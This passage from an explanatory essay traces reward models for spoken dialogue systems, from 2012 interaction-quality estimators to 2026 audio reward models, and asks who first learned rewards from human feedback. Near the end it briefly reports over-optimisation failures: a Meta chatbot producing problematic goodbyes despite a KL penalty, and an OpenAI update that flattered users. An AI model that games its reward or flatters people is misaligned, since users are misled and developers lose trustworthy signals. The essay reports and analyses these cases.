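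The model gave the right score for 91.5% of test samples and 81% of 120 recorded conversations between people and two real systems. GPT-4o's audio version got 58% of those conversations right. However, one of the two systems had produced mostly bad replies and the other mostly good ones, so a judge that only recognised the system's voice could have done quite well. Each sample also contains only one exchange, so the model can't detect when a system has asked the same question three times.

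*Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses interruptions, which the IQ work left out altogether. In Let's Go, the system spoke and then the caller did. Newer systems listen while they talk, so they can interrupt people or fail to stop when someone interrupts them. The reward model takes the user and the system as separate audio tracks, generates one analysis of the content and another of the timing, and outputs 1 only if both content and timing are acceptable. Ultes and Maier's stricter blend followed the same logic by rewarding quality only in successful calls.

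Chen and colleagues call the result an interaction quality score, but neither they nor Ji and colleagues cite the work that introduced the term to this field. Chen and colleagues' model correctly judged 77% of real human-machine conversations, compared with 68% for the best existing models. These percentages fit a test set of 44 conversations, which would make the lead four conversations. The model's accuracy fell to 57% without real recordings in its training data, so synthetic dialogues alone were a poor substitute.

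Neither group trained a dialogue system on its reward model. Chen and colleagues say they lacked the resources. Both reward models are therefore in much the same position as the IQ estimators before 2017, tested for accuracy but not for gaming. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) does train spoken systems, using other AI models' preferences about meaning, sound quality and emotion. In one test with a combined reward, the trained system beat the version it started from on only 52.6% of samples.

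### Who had what first

Dialogue researchers were the first to apply the essential design to conversation. El Asri and colleagues learned a reward from callers' scores in 2012, and by 2016 Su and colleagues had a reward model and a policy learning together from live calls, the same loop that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. The idea was at least as old outside dialogue. Christiano and colleagues cite work by Knox and Stone from 2009 on learning from a human trainer's feedback, and work by Akrour and colleagues from 2011 on preference-based learning. The claim to have been first is weaker for IQ in particular, because Ultes and colleagues proposed the reward in 2012 but published their main experiments in 2017, the same year as those of Christiano and colleagues.

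The IQ work lacked the safeguards later used against over-optimising learned rewards, but with two dozen actions and a thousand dialogues it hardly needed them. Those safeguards have not solved the problem. Meta's chatbot still produced the goodbyes despite a KL penalty and two other reward models, and OpenAI's flattering update passed a trial with real users. Fresh labels have a better record than KL penalties, judging by the Pong and Reddit summarisation experiments.

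In 2012, dialogue researchers could not have had a network that already understood most of what people say. With one, they could have dropped the 16 features and given the estimator the caller's own words, such as "no". They would also have had a far more capable policy to control. But they did have information that chatbot developers would find useful, because they knew which bus route a caller wanted, such as the 28X, and had a record of whether the system had given times for it.
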